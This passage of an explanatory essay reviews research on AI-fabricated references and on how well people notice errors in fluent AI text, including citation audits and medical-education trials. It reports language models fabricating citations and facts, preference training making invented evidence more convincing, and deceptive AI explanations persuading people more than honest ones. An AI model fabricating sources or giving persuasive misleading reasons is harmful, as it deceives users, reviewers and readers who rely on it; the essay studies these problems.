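Suppose a degree raises pay by $10,000, and the effort of getting one costs an able worker the equivalent of $6,000 and a less able worker $14,000. Only the able worker will get the degree, so employers can treat it as evidence of ability. If a machine handed out degrees for $10, both workers would get one and employers would learn nothing. The degree is evidence only because it costs the less able worker more. A language model removes this difference for references, because it can generate a precise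 reference in the same few seconds whether or not the work exists.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found a loss of this kind on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. They had a language model grade how closely each proposal addressed the job, on a scale from 0 to 18, and compared applications from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those from spring and summer 2024. Before the release, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. In 2024, it was equivalent to a cut of $14.85.

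Before ChatGPT, better proposals also predicted better work. Each extra point in a proposal's grade was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the worker finished the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the relationship was practically zero. The 2024 sample is smaller (1,659 jobs against 8,185), but its margin of error is narrow enough to rule out the old value. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted a good rating, but employers can't see that time. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those with higher grades came from workers who had spent less time on them.

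The proposals' grades varied more in 2024 than before, and employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one. But that difference no longer predicted who would do the job well.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. It measured how closely the wording of each application matched the job post. The correlation between this match and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the launch, and it fell even for applications written without the tool. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so workers who tailored their own letters lost some of the benefit of doing so.

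The consequences for hiring are less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market with no written signals, in which the most able fifth of workers won jobs 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or pay in the months after the launch. The two results are compatible because the simulation is mainly about who gets the jobs. However, nobody has observed the simulated shift directly.

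Employers also began to give more weight to applicants' work records, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. The platform keeps these records, and applicants can't write them. Readers of a reference have nothing equally safe to rely on in the text. A fabricated reference may look better because it names a well-known author or a respected journal, but the model supplied those names too.

Complex prose has also become a less reliable sign of quality in scientific papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of preprints by sentence length and syllables per word. Their rough measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex preprints were more likely to have been published among those with no sign of AI assistance,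 but less likely among those with such signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

A reversed relationship is still evidence for anyone who knows whether a model helped write the paper. An editor who knew that one had could count complex prose against the paper. Without that knowledge, the two opposing relationships make complex prose weaker evidence. The study can't establish that AI assistance caused the reversal, because researchers with weaker results may use it more. Kusumegi and colleagues also inferred AI use from abstracts alone, with a detector built on GPT-3.5's rewriting, and it probably missed authors who edited the output heavily.

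None of these three studies measured fabrication. They make it more plausible that the signals readers used to rely on become weaker when text is easy to produce, but they don't provide a likelihood ratio for judging whether a reference is real.

### Cues that still work

Some fabrications look wrong. A reference by "Firstname Lastname", like the one in Ansari's sample, is almost certainly not a finished reference to a real work, and a reader can see that without a database. But unfilled placeholders were the main failure in only 2 of Ansari's 100 references. If 2% of fabrications have a placeholder and no real references do, then not seeing one lowers the estimated probability that a reference is fabricated from 10% to 9.8%.

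*Testing Our Foundations* contains a similar case. A paper from 2025 cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study" and gives its author as "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly". Anyone who knows what "et al." means can see that it is misplaced. The page range is also wrong, but a reader has to open the proceedings to find that no article begins on page 36. A reader would likewise have to look up whether a team of authors had ever published together. Lists of warning signs often mix features like these, though only the misplaced "et al." can be recognised from the form of the citation alone.

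Andrew Luxton-Reilly is one of the researchers on *Testing Our Foundations*, and he knows without looking it up whether he wrote such a paper. This is an extreme case of how experts catch fabricated references. Another reference in the study is faultless in form. It gives the correct title, conference and DOI of a real 2023 paper on AI code generation, but credits it to three prominent researchers who did not write it. Someone who has read the paper may notice the wrong names, but a newcomer has no reason to.

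This evidence comes from knowledge of the literature rather than from the answer's form. *Signaling to Experts* makes a similar distinction in its version of Spence's model, where some firms see a worker's degree and can also partly assess the worker directly. If degrees became easy to get, those firms would still learn as much from their own assessment. But knowledge of a field can also mislead, as with the invented psychology article that Naddaf and Quill analysed.

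Cues also become rarer as people act on them. Suppose 20 of the 100 fabrications in the imaginary list have an oddity that anyone can see, and the author deletes them before submitting the paper. The list improves, with 80 fabrications among 980 references (8.2%), but a reviewer who looks for the same oddities will find none of the 80. Training can have a similar effect before a user sees any text. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, preference training made the invented evidence more convincing.

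How much of this filtering happens is unclear. *Testing Our Foundations* covers only published papers, so it doesn't count the oddities that authors and reviewers had already removed. The misplaced "et al." and "Firstname Lastname" both reached accepted papers, so they don't remove all of them.

The study also shows how weak a warning sign can be when fabrication is rare. Its researchers flagged 464 references because the listed authors didn't match the cited paper's record or an automatic search couldn't find the title. After checking by hand, they confirmed 30 as fabricated, about 6%. Their definition was strict, so the true figure may be higher, but many of the rest were real papers with a missing author or a badly transcribed record. Likewise, if only 1% of the references in the imaginary list were fabricated, a failed lookup would raise the estimated chance of fabrication to 24%, not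 78%.

### What a computer can find in a reference list

A computer may be able to use features of the text that no reader would notice. *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, a 2026 paper by Mobini, Holst and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested this on whole reference lists. For each of about 10,000 published papers, the researchers gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract. GPT-4o had no access to a database and was asked for as many references as the paper had. The researchers then trained software to tell the model's lists from the human authors' lists, using equal numbers of each so that guessing would be right half the time.

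The researchers first looked at the pattern of citations, meaning which works on a list cite one another and how tightly they cluster. From this alone, the software correctly told the model's lists from human ones 61% of the time. It was right about 90% of the time when it compared human lists with random papers from the same field, so the model had come close to reproducing the citation pattern of real bibliographies.

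The titles were more informative. Mobini and colleagues converted each title into an embedding, a string of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. Using the sum of each list's embeddings raised accuracy to 83%, and neural networks that combined the embeddings with the citation pattern reached 93%. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with random numbers, accuracy fell back to chance, so the information is in what the titles mean. Networks trained on GPT-4o's lists also recognised lists by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a lower accuracy of 68% to 80%.

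The titles are all on the page, so this result rules out the strongest claim about form, that a model's text is statistically identical to a person's. Readers are unlikely to be able to use the difference, though, because the model's lists and the human ones overlap heavily on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and most of the variation is spread over several hundred dimensions. The study did not test human readers, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

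The result also concerns who chose the references, not whether they exist. Mobini and colleagues checked GPT-4o's suggestions against a large database and apparently kept only those that matched a real paper. If so, every work on both kinds of list exists, and the software learned which works GPT-4o tends to choose. According to earlier studies that the paper cites, models choose recent and highly cited works, prestigious journals and shorter titles more often than human authors do.

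Even as a test of who compiled a list, the software's 93% accuracy is less impressive outside the experiment. If a model had written 10% of the lists in a collection, and the software misclassified 7% of both the human and the model lists, about 40% of the lists it flagged as model-written would be human work.

### Claims that a reader can check on the page

Some statements contain everything needed to test them. If a chatbot writes that 17 × 24 is 418, the reader can multiply and get 408. If it writes that a politician born in 1970 entered parliament in 1981, at least one of the dates must be wrong, though the reader still has to look up which. Readers can also spot the misprinted penalty in the paper by Kalai and colleagues from the formula alone.

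These checks don't rely on surface form. A wrong product of two numbers looks just like a right one, and a reader catches it by knowing arithmetic. The checks are therefore consistent with the thesis that form is poor evidence, but they show that a reader doesn't always have to consult another source.

A reader with the right training can also check a mathematical proof by asking whether each line follows from the ones before it, without relying on its tone or authority. But if a step relies on a named theorem, as most proofs outside textbooks do at some point, the reader has to find out whether that theorem exists and covers the case.

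Users can test a program by running it. If it calls a function that doesn't exist, it will usually stop with an error as soon as it reaches that line, which is quicker than any way of checking that a journal article exists. Running the program on a few inputs can reveal mistakes but can't rule them out. People also don't always manage to check a program properly in the time they have. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the programming students accepted many wrong programs.

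Readers can also check a summary against the original document if they have it open. In a report, they can often check the calculations but not the inputs. The arithmetic in "In a survey of 1,200 firms, 41%, or 492, had raised prices" is correct, but the survey may never have taken place.

### How strong a "cannot" the argument supports

A reader can sometimes recognise a fabricated reference by its form, because placeholders and garbled author names are visible on the page. Either one is a reason to reject the reference or look it up. But the evidence doesn't support accepting a reference because its form is good. Good form barely changes the chance that a reference is fabricated. That chance depends far more on the model and the kind of question, and it differed widely between the models that Seifi and Seyfi tested.

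The same is probably true of quotations, statistics and biographical details, but the evidence is weaker. The reasons from training apply equally to them, since a model that has learned the format of a statistic but not its value will still produce a number. But the figures in this section are for references, and researchers can fairly easily establish which of those are real.

The claim that fabricated content cannot be recognised by its form is also about present models, and that could change. If a developer trained a model to leave out page numbers whenever it was unsure of them, a missing page number would become a useful cue. The claim would fail for references if someone found a visible feature that appeared in, say, half of all fabricated references and only a tenth of real ones. If 10% of references were fabricated, a reference with that feature would have a 36% chance of being fabricated,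 and one without it a 6% chance. Researchers could look for such a feature using the method of Mobini and colleagues, by training the software on real and fabricated references from the same model.

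## How well people notice errors in fluent AI text

Readers can learn little about an answer's truth from its form, but they can also draw on their knowledge, memory and common sense. In experiments since 2023, many of them in medicine, people have generally done badly at judging answers on unfamiliar subjects without looking anything up. Two older findings from psychology help to explain why.

### Legible type and the Moses illusion

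In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the statements true more often when they were easy to read. A common explanation is that statements that are easy to take in feel familiar, and people treat familiarity as a sign of truth.

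Good grammar and orderly paragraphs also make text easy to understand, and language models produce both in nearly every answer. The 1999 result is about coloured type, which is very different from a page of prose, so it only suggests that readers tend to believe polished writing when they are unsure.

Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", even though they knew the ark was Noah's. Hardly anyone makes this mistake if the question names Nixon instead. People miss the error with Moses because he is also an Old Testament figure and fits the rest of the sentence.

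Fabrications tend to be plausible, like Moses on the ark, rather than obviously wrong, like Nixon. A model generates likely words, so when it gets a name wrong, the wrong name usually comes from the right field. For example, the invented psychology article that Naddaf and Quill analysed listed a first author who does work on its subject. The Moses illusion also shows that readers can miss an error even when they know the correct fact, because they have to recall it at the right moment and a coherent sentence gives them little reason to stop.

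### Measuring sensitivity

Accuracy on a true-or-false test depends on both how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept answers in general. Someone who accepts every answer catches no errors but still scores 50% if half the answers are right.

Signal detection theory separates a reader's sensitivity to errors from their bias towards accepting or rejecting answers. It assumes that each answer gives the reader some impression of being correct. The strength of this impression follows one bell curve for right answers and another, with a slightly lower average, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The reader accepts every answer whose impression is stronger than some cut-off, and a low cut-off means a bias towards accepting.

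If d′ is 0.39 and the cut-off is halfway between the averages, each average is 0.195 standard deviations from the cut-off, which puts 58% of each curve on the correct side. This unbiased reader accepts 58% of the right answers and rejects 58% of the wrong ones, and so is right 58% of the time. The reader would be right 50% of the time with a d′ of 0, 69% with a d′ of 1, and 84% with a d′ of 2.

The value of 0.39 comes from *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a study of 137 trainee general practitioners at four hospitals in China. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o answer 386 questions from a 2024 medical examination and explain each answer. Senior doctors found a wrong answer or a faulty explanation in 87 of the responses. The trainees then judged a set of responses, half right and half wrong, in group sessions so that nobody could look things up.

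The typical trainee accepted 86% of the right responses and 74% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy, averaged over right and wrong responses, was 55.0%. The paper's abstract describes this as the accuracy of detecting errors, which is too generous because the typical trainee caught only 26% of the wrong responses. A reader equally able to tell right from wrong responses, but with no bias towards accepting them, would have caught 58% of the wrong ones but also rejected 42% of the right ones.

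Accepting most answers is sensible when most are right, as about 80% of ChatGPT-4o's were here. Suppose the trainees' rates carried over to 100 ordinary answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The trainees would accept about 69 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so 82% of the answers they accepted would be right, compared with 80% of all the answers. They would also reject 11 right answers to catch 5 wrong ones. Overall, they would judge 74% of the answers correctly, fewer than the 80% they would get by accepting everything. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a doctor may be willing to discard two good answers to avoid one dangerous one.

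Some details of the study are less solid than its main result. Trainees could also answer "uncertain", and the methods section doesn't explain how the researchers counted those answers in a calculation that allows only two responses. The researchers also excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers". These may have come from people with perfect scores or from people who ticked "correct" every time, but including them would change the average accuracy by less than two percentage points either way.

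*Integrating AI into clinical education* also reports that accuracy fell as the questions moved from recalling facts to evaluating patients, while sensitivity rose. It explains this by saying that accuracy adds the correct rejections to the hits, whereas sensitivity subtracts the false alarms from them. But the rate of correct rejections is 1 minus the rate of false alarms, so both sums rise and fall together. A likelier reason is that ChatGPT-4o got about 70% of the evaluation questions wrong, compared with 11% to 23% of the other kinds. If the trainees' set had similar error rates, people who accept most answers would have scored badly on the evaluation questions even if they could tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better.

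Trainees who frequently used AI applied a stricter cut-off when judging answers. This is a change in bias, and it doesn't show that experience with AI made them better at telling good answers from bad.

### When an explanation supports a wrong answer

The trainees only had to mark someone else's work. People who consult a chatbot usually have to make their own decision, and the chatbot's explanation can influence it.

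In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial in which 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third saw no explanation, a third saw a correct AI-generated one, and a third saw a misleading one. The misleading explanations had the same format and about the same length as the correct ones, and often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion. Solan (2026) gives the results for each group in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*.

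| Explanation | Questions answered correctly | Average confidence (3-point scale) | Share of errors that fell on the option promoted by the misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Misleading explanations reduced students' odds of answering correctly to about 0.36 times those of the control group, while correct explanations brought no significant gain. Both kinds raised confidence by about the same amount. With correct explanations, students were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but with misleading ones their confidence was similar in both cases, so it no longer indicated when they might be wrong.

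The control group's results look like guesswork. Exam questions of this type commonly have five options, so someone guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the misleading explanation promotes one of the four wrong options, a quarter of the guesser's errors would fall on that option. The students were right 21% of the time, and 25% of their errors fell on the promoted option. The trial therefore shows how a plausible falsehood affects people who know almost nothing about the question. Researchers define overreliance as accepting a wrong output that one could have rejected, and most of these students probably had no basis for rejecting it.

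The results for the correct explanations are harder to explain. Students in the misleading group chose the option the explanation promoted in about 64% of all answers (70% of the 91% that were wrong). If students given correct explanations had trusted them as much, they would have got well over half the questions right, but they got only 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations described the illness without pointing as clearly to an answer. If so, the trial exaggerates the difference between the harm of bad explanations and the benefit of good ones.

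In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial in the journal that published the trial, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) note that the trial's test-taking setting was artificial. They contrast it with a year-long survey of 372 senior students who used AI on the wards under supervision. Students who engaged more with AI later rated their own AI literacy higher, and those higher ratings were associated with higher self-ratings of critical thinking. Self-ratings are weak evidence that students caught more errors, but supervision may well matter.

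Orson Xu and colleagues gave nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, plain-language explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those are percentage points, explanations improve laypeople's average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than 62% of the time. Even then, the people it misleads may arrive at a clinic convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

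Danry and colleagues studied AI explanations of news headlines in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). An AI system can simply label a false headline as true, or it can give deceptive reasons, for example by linking correct facts in a misleading way. People found such reasons more convincing than honest ones. Neither a habit of reflecting before answering nor their level of trust in AI reliably protected them.

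People found deceptive explanations less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons given. A reader can check from the text alone whether the conclusion follows, but not whether the reasons are true.

Danry and colleagues and Teng and colleagues both used material that was meant to mislead. When a model fabricates while trying to answer a question, it sometimes does so clumsily, so these natural errors should be easier to catch on average. But the trainees in China judged natural errors and still accepted most of them.

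### What followed the early experiments

In one of the first studies of this kind, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and Udo-Imeh (2023) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers and judged 77% to be wordy. Participants in a user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers to the human ones in 35% of cases, because ChatGPT's were thorough and well written.

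The 52% error rate comes from a 2023 chatbot and can't be used to estimate how often current models are wrong. Even if current models make fewer errors, the share that people overlook may not have fallen, because in the later experiment by Wen and colleagues, preference training made it harder for people to notice when programs were wrong.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl and colleagues, 2024) reports that people found information more credible when a conversational agent presented it than when it appeared as static, encyclopedia-style text, partly because the agent gave them a sense of dealing with someone. Credibility judgements also depended on whether people listened or read. The participants only watched or listened to someone else's conversation, and the researchers expect the effect of conversation to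 be stronger when people ask the questions themselves.

A later study, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, separated true texts from false ones. On average, people found texts about as credible in a chatbot conversation as in an online article, which doesn't fit the earlier result well. But false texts gained credibility when they appeared as a chat or in a discussion forum, which suggests that conversation in general has this effect, whether or not a machine is involved. People still rated true texts above false ones in every format, so they could tell them apart to some extent, though the chat format probably made that harder.

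Believing that an AI wrote a text seems to make little difference to how well people notice its errors. In the first of two experiments for the University of Central Florida dissertation *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) gave people AI-generated factual passages that contained inconsistencies, either within the passage or with something outside it. Readers were told that a person had written the passage, that an AI had, or nothing about the author. The supposed author had no significant effect on how many inconsistencies people caught, on their sensitivity, or on their bias. Labelling a text as AI-written may therefore not make anyone read it more critically. A printed caution may not help either. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports that such warnings did not work in a randomised trial with medical students.

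### Does subject knowledge help?

Of the factors that may help people notice errors, subject knowledge has the best evidence. In the study of skin conditions, physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave them a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence.

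Physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, and an explanation shown at that point had a particularly strong effect. As in the Moses illusion, a doctor may have the relevant knowledge but not use it once a plausible answer is on the screen. Forming an opinion first is a simple precaution, but only people who know enough about the subject can take it.

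General reading skills may also help. In exploratory analyses, Flores Cruz found that reading comprehension and working memory predicted how well people detected errors. Both plausibly help readers notice internal contradictions, which requires remembering an earlier sentence. They should help less with an invented statistic that contradicts nothing else in the text.

Expertise also helped in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), which used 2,318 judgements of news texts written by people or by six families of language models. Participants could not tell machine-written text from human writing, whichever model had produced it. Expertise predicted their accuracy better than political views did. These results largely concern who wrote a text, not whether it was true.

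### Can people learn from feedback?

The clearest evidence on feedback also concerns authorship. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 native Czech speakers to each judge 17 pairs of passages about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by the text's human author and the other by GPT-4o. One group learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the other learned their results only at the end.

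People who received immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve. Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups. The most confident answers in the feedback group were usually correct, but the people who were most certain in the other group were right less than half the time.

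Without feedback, the participants were far more likely to be right when they found the human passage easier to read. This suggests that they started with the mistaken belief that readability was a sign of a human author. Feedback weakened this pattern without removing it.

Feedback on truth might not work as well. An author's style runs through a whole passage, so readers can learn to recognise it. If true and fabricated references have almost the same form, as the evidence suggests, practice will not teach people to tell them apart by eye. It could still teach them which subjects a model gets wrong and how unreliable their own hunches are. Learning to distrust their hunches would help even if they got no better at spotting fabrications, because it would give them a reason to check references that look right.

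### Time and attention

More time seems to make readers more suspicious, but not necessarily better at telling errors from correct text. In her second experiment, Flores Cruz presented passages at 100, 300 or 600 words per minute. People at the slowest speed caught more inconsistencies than those at the fastest, and the dissertation concludes that slower presentation improved detection. But the slow readers were also more ready to report an error whether or not there was one, and their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell the two cases apart, was no higher. They therefore caught more errors at least partly because they reported more errors overall, including false ones.

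If a missed error would do serious harm and a check takes little effort, a reader benefits from flagging more of everything, even though the flags don't become more reliable. The experiment doesn't cover time spent on anything besides reading, such as working through a calculation or consulting a reference book.

Errors are harder to notice in long or dense material. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots in three rounds of increasing difficulty. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. They also confused criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness and relevance. Much of this evidence is qualitative, and the tasks and scoring methods changed between rounds, so it's hard to isolate the effect of density. The findings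 are consistent with *Can Humans Tell?*, where fatigue limited how long people could keep up their performance.

### What changes when readers have seen the source

People do much better when they know what the text should contain. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, showed 27 people a picture for six seconds, then a sentence about it, one word at a time. A small model that can process images wrote the sentences, and half of them contained a fabrication, such as an object that was not in the picture or the wrong number of people. The participants judged 84.3% of the 120 sentences correctly, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2 for an unbiased reader.

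The gap between 0.39 for the medical trainees and about 2 here is too large for the source alone to explain. Describing a picture takes no specialist knowledge, whereas the trainees had to judge difficult exam questions. But the participants here had just seen everything they needed to check the sentence, and they got about one in six wrong. People who ask a chatbot for a summary are rarely in that position, because they usually want to avoid reading the original.

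Zhu and colleagues also recorded their participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). When a person caught a fabrication, the brain responded more strongly to the fabricated word than to true words. The difference began about a tenth of a second after the word appeared, in signals linked to attention, and was still present more than half a second later, in signals linked to reconsidering a sentence. When a person missed a fabrication, the brain's response was not detectably different from its response to a true word.

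The researchers then trained software to separate fabricated words from true ones using only the recordings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored up to 0.94 for fabrications the person had caught, but between 0.49 and 0.53 for those the person had missed.

This suggests that readers who miss a fabrication don't feel a vague unease that a better-designed screen could bring out. The evidence is thin, however. Going by the accuracy for each type of error, a typical participant missed only about seven of the 60 fabrications, which is very few for averaging noisy signals, and the study could reliably detect only medium or large differences. The paper suggests at one point that readers may register a conflict subconsciously even when they misjudge the sentence, but its results don't support that, because it found no difference between missed fabrications and true words at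 any stage. The recordings also can't show whether inattention caused the misses or whether the stronger response simply reflected noticing an error.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Some features of these experiments make readers look worse at noticing errors than they are. The trainees in China could not open a textbook, and the people in the Czech study had no reason to care about the passages. In ordinary use, people often ask about things they know, and they can look up whatever seems odd.

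Other features of these studies make readers look better at noticing errors than they would be in ordinary use. All participants in the detection tasks knew there were errors to find, and usually about half of the items were wrong. A person who asks a chatbot for a reading list has no such warning and may see 19 good references before a bad one. The models studied were also old or small. Newer ones make fewer errors, so users may be less watchful, and the remaining errors are likely to concern obscure subjects, where few readers know enough to notice them.

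Surveys of everyday use can't show which set of distortions is larger. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among the 187 who used language models, 68% reported having encountered fabrications, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. More than half of those who had encountered fabrications said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and 5% relied on intuition or common sense. These answers cover only the fabrications that people noticed, so they can't show how many others people believed.

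The survey suggests that many people don't become much more careful afterwards. When asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, although some had been sceptical from the start. Others adjusted their trust to the stakes, and one said they trusted the output completely when it was acceptable to be wrong. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on output from language models without checking its accuracy.

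A better test would observe people using a current model for their own work. They could look up anything they liked, and nobody would plant errors or tell them how many to expect. Specialists would later check every claim the model made, including those the user never questioned. The researchers would then know whether each claim was true and whether the user had accepted it, rejected it or looked it up.

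If users rejected 80% of the fabrications on sight and accepted 90% of the true claims, their d′ would be about 2.1, and the results from the medical trainees would be a poor guide to ordinary use. Users with a d′ near 0.4 could still be fairly safe if they looked up false claims much more often than true ones. If they looked up both equally often, their suspicions would not help them decide what to check, and they would have to check nearly everything to catch nearly all the fabrications.

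## What reviewers, editors and courts have let through

Most participants in the experiments on noticing errors had little at stake and couldn't look anything up. Peer reviewers (the researchers who assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it), editors, judges and opposing lawyers can look up whatever they like, and scrutinising documents is part of their job. Published papers and court filings are therefore a real-world test of how many fabrications get past them.

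### Counting references that match nothing

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers come from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles, and from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers that no journal has yet reviewed. The servers are arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

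Software searched two large databases for the title of each reference and found a match for 95.1%. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar reduced that share further.

Many of the remaining references are real. The work may be in an obscure journal, or the software may have garbled its title. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a smaller audit of survey papers about AI, attributed 78.5% of its 939 unmatched references to parsing errors and 16.4% to dead DOIs. The other 5.1% had no close counterpart in the databases.

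The larger audit therefore estimates how many references are fabricated without identifying which ones. It treats the unmatched rate from before language models were widely used as the normal level of error and counts only the excess as fabrication. For example, if 1.0% of references had matched nothing in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, it would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to fabrication.

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That amounts to about 12,700 fabricated references in one month, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, assuming the trend continued to December.

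This calculation works only if the normal level of error stayed the same. It may have risen, because some authors now ask a chatbot to format their reference lists, and the chatbot may reword the title of a real paper, which would then count towards the excess. But the audit also misses references that combine a real title with invented authors. The rise still seems related to language models, since arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more excess references (a correlation of 0.44).

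Fabricated references usually make up a small part of a paper's reference list. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references match nothing rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match nothing rose by only 0.018 points. A reviewer who came across a fabricated reference would usually have found it among dozens of real ones.

### Why a second audit found far fewer

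In an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), only one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

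These papers also came from PubMed Central, but the total for more than three years is only half what *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates for that archive in a single month. The rates per paper also differ, so the sizes of the two collections can't explain the gap. PubMed Central papers have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

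The *Lancet* audit could check only references that had an identifier, such as a DOI. That covered 97.1 million of about 126 million references and left out 23%. For each reference it checked, the audit's software fetched the record for the identifier and compared it with the details in the reference. If the two didn't match and several filters found no innocent reason, the software searched four databases for the work.

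Fabrications may be concentrated in that 23%. A reader's comment below Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests why. Few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers, so publishers or the archive probably add most of them by automatic matching. A fabricated reference would then get an identifier only if the software matched it to the wrong paper. The skipped references would account for the whole gap if about 1.1% of them were fabricated, which is believable.

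The experiment by Linardon and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because most of its fabricated references had a DOI that opened an unrelated article. The *Lancet* method should catch many of those if journals keep the DOIs. Some of the gap may therefore come from real papers with reworded titles. A title search finds no match for these papers, but they would probably pass a comparison with the right record.

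The *Lancet* total is best read as a minimum, although the software behind it had a precision of 91%, so about 9 in every 100 references it flagged as fabricated probably weren't. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about its methods.

A third estimate is closer to the higher figure. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to scan more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of those, 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the full sample, seven times the *Lancet* rate for the same year. The true share could be higher because they didn't check the rest by hand. If that rate held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain such a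 reference. But their sample covered every field, and some papers had untraceable references before chatbots existed.

These totals don't include real papers cited for claims that aren't in them. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI citations of real work are the bigger problem, and that researchers are still far from being able to detect them.

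### Bad references before chatbots

Reviewers let reference errors through long before 2022. The *Lancet* letter cites systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. Most of these errors were probably wrong details about real works. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026), Hosseini and David Resnik suppose that researchers rarely invented whole references themselves, and they know of no reported cases.

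Untraceable references existed before ChatGPT came out. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, describe one such reference in a paper from a 2022 security conference. The paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" and places it at another conference the year before, but they searched that conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper. Some references of this kind may point to internal reports that outsiders can't see.

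Xu and colleagues wrote a program called CiteVerifier to look for invalid references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these and found that more than half were real. They confirmed 739 as invalid, including 603 that they couldn't trace to any work.

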